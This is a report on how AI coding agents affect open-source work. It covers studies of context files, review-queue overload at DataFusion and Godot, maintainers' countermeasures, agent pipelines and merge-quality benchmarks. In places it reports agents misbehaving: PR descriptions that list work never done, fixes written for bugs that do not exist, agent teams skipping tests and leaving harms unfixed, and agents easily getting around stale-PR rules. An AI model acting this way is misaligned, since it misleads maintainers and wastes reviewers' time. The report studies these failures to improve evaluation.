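### What context files do to an agent's work

Researchers have tested context files more directly than any other documentation, by running agents on the same tasks with and without them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, used four agents and two sets of tasks. The first set was 300 issues from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real bugs, in projects that had no context files. The second was 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written their own context files.

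On SWE-bench, generated context files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points and raised the cost by 20%. On the second set they lowered success by about 2 points and raised the cost by 23%. The cost increases were statistically significant, but the changes in success were not (p = 0.87 and 0.37). The table gives success rates for the second set.

| Model | No context file | Generated file | Developers' file |
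|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Context files written by developers raised success by an average of 2.4 points, which was also not significant, and increased costs by up to 19%. Most of that gain came from Qwen, the weakest model, and the other three gained only about 0.5 points on average. The clearest result is that developers' files did better than generated ones (p = 0.038). The significance tests in the full *Evaluating AGENTS.md* paper don't support the claim, made in its abstract on the ICLR conference's website, that context files tend to reduce success.

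The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which made the runs more expensive. Nearly all the files generated by three of the four models contained an overview of the project, but overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

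*Evaluating AGENTS.md* found that generated files did help once the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation. The generated files then raised success by an average of 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. The researchers left Claude Code out of this test to save money.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that these files reduced time and token use. They had Codex redo 124 small merged PRs from ten projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell by 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell by 17%. They checked 50 results to make sure that the agent had made a serious attempt, but they didn't test whether the code was correct.

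These savings don't quite contradict the higher costs found at ETH, because output was only a small part of the tokens Codex used, and the median total, including everything it read, was 1% higher with the file. Lulla and colleagues also didn't calculate the cost in money. The PRs they used changed at most 100 lines, and they chose projects whose context files covered conventions, structure and purpose.

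In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, Osmani (2026) suggests that generated files repeat what an agent can find for itself, while developers' files contain information it can't. This explanation fits the success rates and the experiment with deleted documentation, but it doesn't explain why developers' files also raised costs in the ETH study.

The content of the instructions may explain more of the difference. A warning about slow tests can save time. The context file of opshin, a compiler, warns that its full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that with the file, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, though a result from five tasks is only suggestive. An instruction to test everything uses more time. In the ETH study, removing the testing instructions from generated files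 cut GPT-5.2's cost by 21% on the second set of tasks, with no significant change in success.

Khatri tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than the models in the ETH study, and again found that context files had no clear effect on success. Claude passed 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. But Khatri used only 17 tasks, and calculates that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

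Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because one used Codex and the other used Claude, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or impossible for the other. Difficulty plausibly depends on the agent, but the ETH study also ran Codex, so the difference in agents can't fully explain the disagreement.

Arman and Molybog tested other kinds of documentation more broadly. When an agent couldn't see the source file, a good description raised the average share of tests it passed from 8% to 71%. When the agent could see the file, neither a compact description nor notes retrieved from past tasks improved on giving it the issue alone. This held for two model families and ten projects, and they confirmed that their method could detect a real improvement. SWE-agent's small gain in SWD-Bench is evidence against this, but the combined results suggest that an agent with access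 to readable code gets little from a description of it.

### False documentation compared with missing documentation

Incorrect documentation harms a language model's understanding of code, but missing or incomplete documentation does not necessarily do the same. De Macedo and da Costa attribute this finding to an experiment by Macke and Doyle. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that missing documentation had minimal impact. The two accounts therefore shouldn't count as separate confirmation, and the models tested are now old.

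The result makes sense if the model can read the code. Without documentation, it works from the code alone, whereas false documentation gives it a second account that conflicts with the code, and it may follow the wrong one.

Missing documentation can be just as harmful when the code doesn't contain the answer. Arman and Molybog wrote a small access-control program that applied its rules in the order they arrived. Only the description explained that the program was meant to apply them by priority and let a refusal override a permission of equal priority. A model asked to add a function that followed the intended behaviour failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. The same happened in two other programs. A description that only restated readable code made no difference.

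Removing a false statement doesn't always help, either. In the pyflow experiment from the previous section, deleting the outdated test command saved Claude no work.

If nobody can confirm a statement about what the code does, it is usually safest to delete it, since readers can check the code. If the unconfirmed statement instead explains an intention or a rule that the code doesn't show, someone should ask the people who know, because deleting it could remove the only record.

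### A test for a generated page

A team can combine these methods to test a single page. The first step is to run every command in a clean environment, exactly as written and in order, and compare the results with those described on the page. The author's machine is a poor place to do this because it may already have a tool or setting that is missing from the instructions.

Next, someone checks a random sample of the factual statements against the code, along with every statement about security, deleting data or default settings, where a mistake could do the most damage. A sample with no errors gives only limited reassurance. If 5% of the statements in a long manual were false, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 21% of the time.

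Then the team, without looking at the documentation page, writes questions that real readers would need to answer and confirms the answers by running the program. Questions taken from the page would only test whether readers can find sentences in it.

The team also prepares a version of about half the length. An agent might have written this page for tally:

```
# Summing a column

The `sum` command provides a simple and powerful way to add up a
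column of numbers in a text file. It is designed to be robust and
works with a wide range of files. To use it, give the name of the
column, followed by the name of the file:

  tally sum amount a.csv

The command reads each row in turn, adds the values in the column
and prints the total. The first line of the file must contain the
column names. The file does not need a final newline. If a value
is not a number, tally stops and prints the row number.
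```

The shorter version has 46 words instead of 107:

```
# Summing a column

  tally sum amount a.csv

This adds up the "amount" column. The first line of the file must
contain the column names. The file does not need a final newline.
If a value is not a number, tally stops and prints the row number.
```

One question could be what tally does with a row containing "n/a", and another could be which command adds up the "price" column in `b.csv`. Both versions contain the answers.

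Each reader should see only one version, because someone who has read the full page will remember it when they get the short one. Agents should start a new session for each test. The test should also match real use. If agents will have the repository open, they should have it in all three conditions, including the one without the page. People who will have only the manual in practice should get no other material in the test.

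Readers should be able to answer "I don't know", which separates missing information from misleading information. The results for a whole manual, with 20 questions, might look like this:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Full manual | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Half-length manual | 17 | 0 | 3 |

The manual clearly helps, and readers of the shorter version give as many correct answers without the two wrong ones. The team should keep the shorter version, check the three questions that its readers couldn't answer, and restore any fact that matters. The cuts would have gone too far if readers of the short version had given only 12 correct answers, and the project might not need a manual if readers had scored 17 without one.

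A difference of one or two answers could be chance, so the team should repeat the test with several readers and decide beforehand how large a drop it will accept. The team can reuse the questions when the code changes, after checking that the expected answers are still right.

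## Handling more contributions than people can review

A project can fall behind even if every pull request it receives is correct and well described, because somebody has to read each one. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026). The number of people who know a project well enough to judge changes to it has probably grown far more slowly.

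Changes that each look fine can also make a program worse when combined. Several contributors sent Apache DataFusion patches for its handling of subqueries, which are queries nested inside other queries. Each patch added a special case for some new query, and a reviewer who saw only that patch might well have approved it. But Lamb says that each one also introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped the patches and are designing a general solution.

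### How a review queue grows

Suppose a project's reviewers have 20 hours a week between them and spend 30 minutes on each PR. They can get through 40 a week. If 55 arrive, the queue grows by 15 a week, so a queue of 300 reaches 500 in about 13 weeks:

(500 − 300) ÷ (55 − 40) ≈ 13.3

If the reviewers take the oldest PR first, a new one now waits 12.5 weeks (500 ÷ 40), up from 7.5 weeks when the queue held 300. The result would be the same even if all 55 weekly PRs were good.

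The reviewers could start with a three-minute check for duplicates, broken rules and changes with no stated purpose. If this check rejects 40% of PRs, the weekly work looks like this:

| Task | PRs | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 55 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Full review | 33 | 30 | 16.5 |
| Total | | | 19.25 |

The work now barely fits into 20 hours. The queue would start growing again if arrivals rose to 58 a week. If the check rejected 30% of PRs instead of 40%, the work would take 22 hours.

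The 45 minutes left over each week would hardly reduce the backlog. Each PR now takes an average of 21 minutes, so the reviewers could clear about two extra PRs a week and would need almost two years to get from 500 to 300. Running the first check on the whole backlog would remove 200 PRs in 25 hours, if the same share failed.

A check this quick will make mistakes. In this example, it rejects 22 PRs a week. If one in ten of those deserved a full review, the project would turn away more than 100 useful contributions a year.

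### How Apache DataFusion's queue reached 500

The two queue lengths above come from DataFusion, which had about 300 open PRs in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first PR there each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 PRs in under three hours on 3 September. Several accounts sent PRs to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some submitted over 500 PRs.

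Lamb believes most of these people meant well. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects isn't obviously doing anything wrong, but the maintainers of those projects have to read what it sends.

Lamb used to review newcomers' PRs first because the project needed more programmers and he saw teaching them as an investment. In his October post, he explains why he stopped. His comments on new PRs often drew what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes, so he doubted that anyone was learning from them. Meanwhile, established contributors were waiting weeks for his reviews. Larger projects also slowed, including work on join ordering (how a database chooses the order in which to combine tables). He admits that he also starts too many things at once.

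The volume also delayed automated tests. DataFusion belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, whose CI jobs used to start within a minute or two but took more than seven hours to start on some days that autumn. PRs that nobody would merge could therefore delay tests for useful ones.

The maintainers responded with several changes:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Some accounts had many PRs open at once | Contributors without write access may have three open PRs, not counting drafts |
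| Agents submitted PRs without supervision | The AI policy asks agents to open PRs only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close the others sooner |
| Authors ignored review comments or pasted in an agent's answer | A script labels prolific authors, and maintainers close their PRs much more readily |
| CI jobs waited for hours | Tests run in contributors' own copies of the repository and use their GitHub capacity |
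| Maintainers approved PRs apparently because an agent had | Lamb tries to go through approved PRs before the merge and requests changes more often |

Moving the tests had the clearest effect, and CI on the main repository went back to taking minutes. The other results are harder to judge. The number of open PRs was still rising when Lamb wrote on 1 December, and he doesn't expect that to change. It might have risen faster without the new rules, but there is no similar project without them to compare it with.

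The number of open PRs may also be a poor measure of what Lamb wants to achieve. He now gives priority to PRs from people who use the software, from previous contributors, and from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history, as well as PRs that another contributor has approved. If he reviews those first and leaves the rest, the queue can keep growing even as important PRs get reviewed faster.

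DataFusion also had a rule for closing inactive PRs, but agents can easily get around it. According to guide text in a GitHub comment by Lamb (alamb), the project marks a PR as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it a week later. Any comment removes the stale label, and an agent can write one in seconds.

### Who else has this problem

In October 2026, the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming PRs were low-quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*), rising to nearly a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Respondents from large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Maintainers of large projects said their biggest worry about AI was burnout, while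 maintainers of smaller projects worried more about code quality.

The survey records maintainers' impressions, and its figure combines low-quality work with AI-generated work, so maintainers who received many good agentic PRs could still report a high share. The survey is better evidence of how maintainers feel about the load than of how much of it is worthless.

People in the survey who used AI said it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut their review time by more than 40%. Even if both savings are real, reviewers could still end up with more work. If contributors used the time they saved to write twice as many PRs, and each took 60% as long to review, total review time would be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times the original. The savings also shrank on harder tasks, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex ones.

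*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates that AI added about 520 PRs a week across 294 repositories, or roughly 27,000 over a year. That averages fewer than two extra PRs a week for each repository, which most teams could probably manage. But if large projects get most of them, as the survey suggests, a few teams will have far more.

Godot, an open-source game engine, struggled with both the number of PRs and doubt about who had written them. In February 2026, its maintainer Verschelde said the team had to "second guess every PR from new contributors" several times a day, according to PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*. The only workable solution he could see was more money to pay maintainers.

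On 30 June, Godot announced stricter rules for contributions. It already banned accounts that used autonomous agents, and now requires people to write all substantial code themselves (Godot, 2026). Anyone with three or fewer merged PRs also needs permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code, but can still send bug fixes and documentation. PC Gamer reports that the new rules also forbid AI-generated text in conversations between people. Contributors may still use AI for small jobs such as code completion.

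AI caused only part of Godot's backlog. Outlook Respawn reports that the backlog had built up over several years because interest in the engine was growing, review standards were strict and there were too few reviewers. Banning AI code won't solve any of those problems. The limit on newcomers' features may help, because features usually take longer to review than small fixes.

### What each response filters and whom it harms

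Maintainers have tried many ways to reduce the load. The table compares the main ones.

| Response | What it keeps out | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on open PRs | Large batches from one account | A newcomer with several good fixes |
| Disclosure rule | Nothing directly, but reviewers can sort PRs | Honest contributors, if reviewers turn down whatever they disclose |
| Ban on AI-written code | PRs whose authors admit using AI or seem to have used it | Experienced developers who tested their work, and people whom reviewers wrongly suspect |
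| Limits based on account history | New or unknown accounts | Students and other beginners |
| Approval before a PR | Features that nobody wants | People with a small fix, who have to wait |
| Closing to outsiders | All outside code | Users who have already fixed a bug |
| Maintainers' own agents | Outside code the agents can replace | People who hoped to learn by contributing |

In June 2026, GitHub introduced limits on how many PRs an account without write access can have open in a repository. Maintainers set the limit and can exempt people they trust (GitHub, 2026). PRs that someone's agent opens count towards that person's limit, but drafts don't. Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Since 28 October, maintainers have also been able to automatically exempt accounts that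 reach a certain age or number of merged PRs (Chiang, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, 2026).

Early users like the caps. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says enthusiastic users were sending the project many near-identical PRs even before AI made the problem worse. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the cap has helped his team want to review PRs again. But GitHub picked these comments to promote the feature and gives no figures for review time or queue length.

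A per-account cap would have stopped the account that sent DataFusion 12 PRs, but it doesn't help when many accounts send one PR each. That is a serious weakness, because the number of first-time authors at DataFusion more than tripled, and Raskin and colleagues found that most accounts behind PRs labelled as slop had opened only one. The caps also apply to each repository separately, so someone could have three open PRs in each of 20 repositories, 60 in total, without breaking any limit. GitHub says it is looking for ways to control this.

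Maintainers can also refuse all outside PRs, as tldraw does. GitHub added settings for this by February 2026, and in June it let projects restrict issues to collaborators too. Ladybird, a web browser, no longer takes outside PRs, though *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that its policy doesn't show that AI was the only reason. Refusing every outside PR saves maintainers the work of reviewing them, but it also shuts out users who have already found and fixed a bug. Flue avoids some of this loss by turning each PR into an issue or discussion, so its maintainers still hear about the problem.

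Chiang is more concerned about closing issues to outsiders, because people who don't write code mainly use them to report problems. Chiang also warns against treating restrictions on outside contributions as a security measure. In the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, two attacks that spread through open-source packages, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that people already trusted, so excluding strangers would not have stopped either attack.

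Of 221 large or widely used projects on a list that Chiang cites, 24 ban AI-generated contributions. Most of the rest allow them with conditions, such as disclosure or human review.

Contributors can also easily evade a ban by not disclosing that they used AI. De Icaza sent Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production, and he was open about how he had used AI. Godot rejected it. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements and now finds it easier to keep them in its own copy of the engine. He argues that rules like Godot's punish people for being honest and keep good fixes out of the shared project. The Godot Foundation worries that heavy AI users may not understand their code well enough to repair it later. Talking with a fix's author might resolve that concern, which testing the fix in production doesn't fully address.

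Disclosure rules are gentler and popular with maintainers. CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud software, found that over half of its survey respondents wanted people to disclose AI assistance every time, and another 20% wanted it in certain cases. An *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* for the 3D program Blender argues that reviewers should know whether a person is there to learn from their feedback, because they sometimes spend longer teaching a new developer than it would take to write the change themselves. But these rules depend on people following them, and about one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey never mention using AI.

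Many projects close the PRs they don't want. This was the most common countermeasure against slop (48.4%) in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies. The rqlite database project, for example, may close such PRs without comment. Other projects ask contributors to get approval first. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, does this because it receives 1,000-line PRs for features nobody requested.

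Tests can also filter PRs. According to Chiang, PRs haven't been a problem for curl because nobody has to review one until it passes all 200 of the project's CI jobs. This saves people's time but uses more computer time, and a shortage of computers can cause long waits, such as DataFusion's seven-hour ones. A PR can pass every job and still add something the project doesn't want.

### What happens to newcomers

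*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* found that people who contributed only once sent more PRs after AI tools arrived, but the share that projects merged was 18.18% lower than expected. This was the study's strongest result. Many of the extra PRs may have been worse, or maintainers may have had less patience with all of them, so the result doesn't show that maintainers became unfair to beginners.

*You can contribute if you* (2026), another study of AI policies, reports why the Zig programming language project bans AI completely. The project sees reviewing someone's first PR as an investment in a person who might help for years. If an agent wrote the PR, the maintainers spend the same time but learn less about whether that person is likely to stay.

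Suppose 20 newcomers send one PR each, every review takes 30 minutes, and two of the newcomers become regular contributors. Reviewers have then spent 5 hours for each regular contributor gained. If 60 newcomers send PRs and still only two stay, that rises to 15 hours. A team might then reasonably stop reviewing first PRs, but it would lose the two newcomers who would have become regular contributors.

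Only 17 projects in the study (8%) explicitly set different rules for new and regular contributors. Six, including Firefox and the compiler toolkit LLVM, protect their easiest issues from AI so that beginners can work on them. This helps people who want to learn start contributing, whereas Lamb's preference for older accounts makes that harder. Lamb recognises that newcomers need a record to get attention and need attention to build a record, but he trusts that motivated people will manage.

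DataFusion's label for prolific authors is easier on beginners than a rule about account age, because a student with a new account and one PR won't get the label.

Frank Wiles, a steering council member for the web framework Django, thinks a project can close PRs automatically without driving beginners away, as long as it explains what was wrong and how to fix it, and is especially kind about it. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, says Django's version of this is "working surprisingly well" but gives no numbers. He also suggests closing the issue tracker at weekends, reasoning that anyone who really needs a fix will come back on Monday, and using Vouch, a system that lets people take part only after a trusted maintainer approves them.

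GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning first-time contributors, which is why they are optional. A project could check for this by comparing how many first-time contributors get a second PR merged before and after it adopts a restriction. It could also fully review a random sample of the PRs it closed to see how many were useful.

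### Maintainers who run their own agents

Vercel's AI SDK had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open PRs by late June 2026. Its maintainers were already using agents, but a person still had to work through every change from the start. Their software factory does most of the preparation for each review, so the reviewer starts with evidence.

*Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes how the factory's agents handled one request. On 24 July, a user asked for a way to block certain websites in OpenAI's web search. One agent labelled the issue as a feature request. Another wrote a small test to confirm that the feature didn't exist, then wrote a specification for it. A third wrote the code and ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked, and a fourth reviewed the change and rated its risks as low or none. Grammel read the evidence and the code before merging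 the change. The factory also prepared versions of the change for two older releases, which the team used to skip because it took too long.

Open issues fell from a peak of 1,022 to 844 by early August, about 17%, even though more than 100 new ones arrived each month. The factory closed over 75% of the issues closed in July. Grammel and Dodds don't say how many of the nearly 800 open PRs remain, so the fall in issues may not mean there is less to review. Vercel also sells the services the factory runs on, so it has a reason to present the factory favorably.

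Astro reports a larger drop, from over 200 open issues to about 30. In *How we built a software factory*, Phillips describes a pipeline in which separate agents reproduce a bug, find its cause, check whether the behaviour is intended and then write a fix. Astro separated these jobs because a single model tends to write a fix even when there is no bug. The pipeline then publishes a trial version, and opens a PR only after the person who reported the bug confirms that the fix works.

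This last step moves some of the testing to someone who has the problem and wants it solved, but it can't show whether the fix breaks something for other people. Astro's agents kept changing one condition in the code to fix a series of related bugs, and the change caused new faults elsewhere because no test covered it. The agents stopped trying to change the condition after the maintainers added a comment explaining what it was for.

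Both projects choose the model, the instructions and the tests themselves, so they learn where their agents can be trusted. Grammel, quoted by MacManus, suggests that other projects consider running their own agents instead of relying on the community's, because this can shorten reviews. Doing so is harder for a volunteer with no budget, and it leaves fewer simple bugs for beginners to fix.

### Agents that review other agents' work

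Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. AI reviews can also become a burden. *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews* (mergesort, 2026) mocks Claude for answering a small change with a checklist, praise and far-fetched worries. In response, mergesort wrote a REVIEW.md file that tells Claude to report only concrete bugs, each in at most two sentences and 60 words unless the evidence needs more. If Claude finds none, it should write "No actionable findings in this PR."

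The new reviews are much shorter, and the developer is far happier with them. Nobody compared how many bugs Claude found before and after, so a team that copies the file should try it on some old PRs with known bugs to check that the shorter reviews still catch them.

An agent's approval can also lead people to check less. Lamb sees maintainers increasingly often approve a PR seemingly only because a coding agent did, and thinks the code is getting worse as a result. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describe tired reviewers and PRs that get through without the human review they should have had.

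Adding more agents doesn't necessarily restore the missing checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of agents were less likely than a single agent to test their work, discover harm or fix the harm they found. These three behaviours accounted for most of the difference in safety between teams and single agents. The paper attributes this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because another might do it.

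Making one agent the safety lead brought the team's behaviour back close to that of a single agent. Changes in testing, discovering and fixing explained about 76% of the improvement. Giving the team a safety document helped a little, but those behaviours explained only 6% of its effect, so the document seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them check more. Using both worked most reliably. The experiments suggest that a project with separate agents for writing, testing and reviewing should make one of them, or a person, responsible for confirming that somebody ran the test, although they didn't study pull request review.

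In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc compared 689 maintainers who adopted GitHub's AI reviewer with others who hadn't yet or never did. Adopters then handled about 10% more PRs, with 14% more review comments on each. PRs from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising.

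Most of these bots were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a dependency. Accounts run by AI agents opened only 1.7% of the PRs, so the finding that bot PRs took longer to merge is weak evidence about agentic ones. Maintainers also chose when to start using the reviewer. Some may have started because their workload was already rising, which would make the reviewer appear to cause an increase that would have happened anyway.

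### Better AI contributions at SwiftTerm

De Icaza estimates that AI was involved in about 80% of the pull requests he receives for SwiftTerm. The early AI fixes he saw in other people's copies of the project were often wrong and hid the symptoms of deeper bugs. Over the past year, AI fixes have become roughly right.

He starts by having both Claude and ChatGPT review a patch, rather than reading it line by line himself. They regularly find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He passes the useful findings on to the contributor. If the contributor has disappeared and the bug is important, he finishes the fix himself. He pays for the models because not everyone who contributes in their spare time can afford the best ones.

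Lamb and de Icaza use similar tools but reached very different conclusions, probably in part because their projects differ. De Icaza knows his seven-year-old library thoroughly and believes that each PR comes from a user with a real problem. Lamb's project, DataFusion, gets many of its PRs from people who may never have used it. De Icaza acknowledges that his approach would be hard to scale to a large project with only a few core maintainers. He has also met contributors who paste his comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it writes, and he says that even an occasional one can enrage a maintainer.

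## Building an evaluation that catches these failures

Lamb and de Icaza both judge a contribution by how much of a maintainer's time it takes and whether it helps users. Comparisons of coding agents rarely measure either. They usually count how many of an agent's changes pass tests or how many of its pull requests get merged.

A pull request can pass every test even if it fixes a bug that somebody else fixed last week, or if its description lists work the agent never did or takes five minutes to read. Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a benchmark that reuses them may fail a correct fix that works differently.

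### What a merge depends on

A merge shows that somebody accepted a change, but not that anyone checked it. In Qi and colleagues' data, operators merged about two thirds of their own agents' accepted performance fixes within an hour, nearly all without any comments. The wavesurfer.js fix that didn't work was one of these quick merges, and any merge rate would count it as a success.

A project's past treatment of agents also predicts whether it will merge the next fix. Qi and colleagues calculated what share of agentic PRs each repository had merged before a given fix arrived:

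| Share of earlier agentic PRs merged | Fixes | Share of these fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 165 | 33% |
| Between 40% and 91% | 521 | 57% |
| Over 91% | 255 | 84% |

The full statistical model had a fit of 0.232. Leaving out the repository's history lowered it to 0.145, while leaving out the agent's identity and the style of its descriptions lowered it only to 0.217.

Suppose two agents write equally good fixes. One sends 80% of its fixes to projects that merge 84% of agentic PRs and the rest to projects that merge 33%, so its merge rate is about 74%. The other does the reverse and gets about 43%. The 31-point gap comes entirely from where they sent their fixes. In practice, a project's merge history may partly reflect quality, since a project that merged many earlier agentic PRs may have received better ones.

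The code makes some difference to whether a fix is merged. Deleted lines made up 26% of the changed lines in the typical merged fix and 15% in the typical rejected one, and the pattern held for each of the three largest agents. Fixes that replace existing code seem to be merged more often than fixes that add new code to it.

Copilot sent both kinds to a project that improves the graphics of the game Skyrim. The merged fix, which added seven lines and deleted six, made a calculation run only when an overlay is visible. The rejected change was the caching one described earlier, whose benefit a reviewer questioned. It added 123 lines and deleted 40 across ten files.

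Qi and colleagues also used Claude Opus to judge 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. Without access to the outcomes, the model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. Picking the fix with the larger share of deleted lines would have identified the merged one in only 24. A merge is therefore some evidence of quality, at least when comparing fixes by the same agent in the same project.

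Merge rate also counts a PR as a full success when a maintainer had to finish the work. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agentic PRs and found that reviewers had asked for corrections in 28 and added their own commits to another 28. Reviewers did one or the other in 29 of the 49 Copilot PRs. They mostly dealt with missing tests, CI settings and project conventions, and nobody recorded how long this took them.

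### FrontierCode and its scores

Cognition, which makes Devin, has built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

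| What FrontierCode grades | How |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the agent's function names and wording |
| Nothing else breaks, and the build and style checks pass | The project's own commands |
| The agent's tests are meaningful | They must fail on the old code |
| The change stays within its scope | Limits on which files and how many lines it may change |
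| The code suits the project | A language model compares the diff with written criteria |

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge an attempt that fails one. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

One task shows what this adds to ordinary tests. The task was to add a function that prints warnings in a C++ project and make every existing warning use it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

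Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the agent should fix both. Every model in the table scored lower than on version 1.1. The table is sorted by percentage points lost, from fewest to most.

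| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

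These scores don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. No attempt can score above 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts cleared every blocker. If those attempts met an average of 90% of the criteria by weight, then about 51% of all its attempts cleared every blocker.

While preparing version 2.0, Cognition found that merged code often needed improvement too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged pull request, and one audit found a security flaw in a project's own code. An evaluation that used every merged human change as the reference solution would have reproduced such mistakes.

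### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed the tests

FrontierCode's maintainers write their criteria in advance and don't read each agent's submission. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review actual patches from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in Python projects. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

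Five models had written 265 patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 38% of them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divides the agents' results by 0.68. This raises the agents' rate to about 55%, and METR concludes that roughly half of their test-passing patches would not be merged.

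The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted share for agents could be as low as 47% or as high as 70%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Reviewers rejected some patches for poor style or for breaking other code, and others because they didn't solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. Unlike most human contributors, the agents got one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim they are incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do much better.

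Neither FrontierCode nor METR's study scores the pull request description or gives an agent credit for not opening a pull request. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes each task as a repository with a single issue to fix, and METR used issues that the projects later fixed. A FrontierCode task may involve documentation through the project's conventions, but the benchmark doesn't score it separately. DoGBench scores the decision to leave documentation alone, and SWD-Bench tests what readers can learn from documentation, but neither covers the rest of a contribution.

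### What to measure

An evaluation of the whole contribution needs several measures, because an agent can easily improve one of them at the expense of another.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unwanted PR rate | Share of the tasks needing no PR on which the agent opens one |
| Missed-work rate | Share of the tasks needing a PR on which it opens none |
| False claims | Number of false or unsupported statements per PR |
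| Unmentioned changes | Number of important changes per PR that the description leaves out |
| Review minutes | Time that people spend on a PR, from opening it to a final decision |
| Repeated objections | Share of a reviewer's general corrections that the agent ignores in later PRs |
| Repair minutes | Time that people spend fixing or removing a change after the merge |

Documentation needs its own test, such as the one described earlier that compares answers to questions with and without a page. The evaluation should also keep running hidden tests, since a pull request can be polite, honest and brief but contain code that doesn't work.

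### Tasks where the right action is to open nothing

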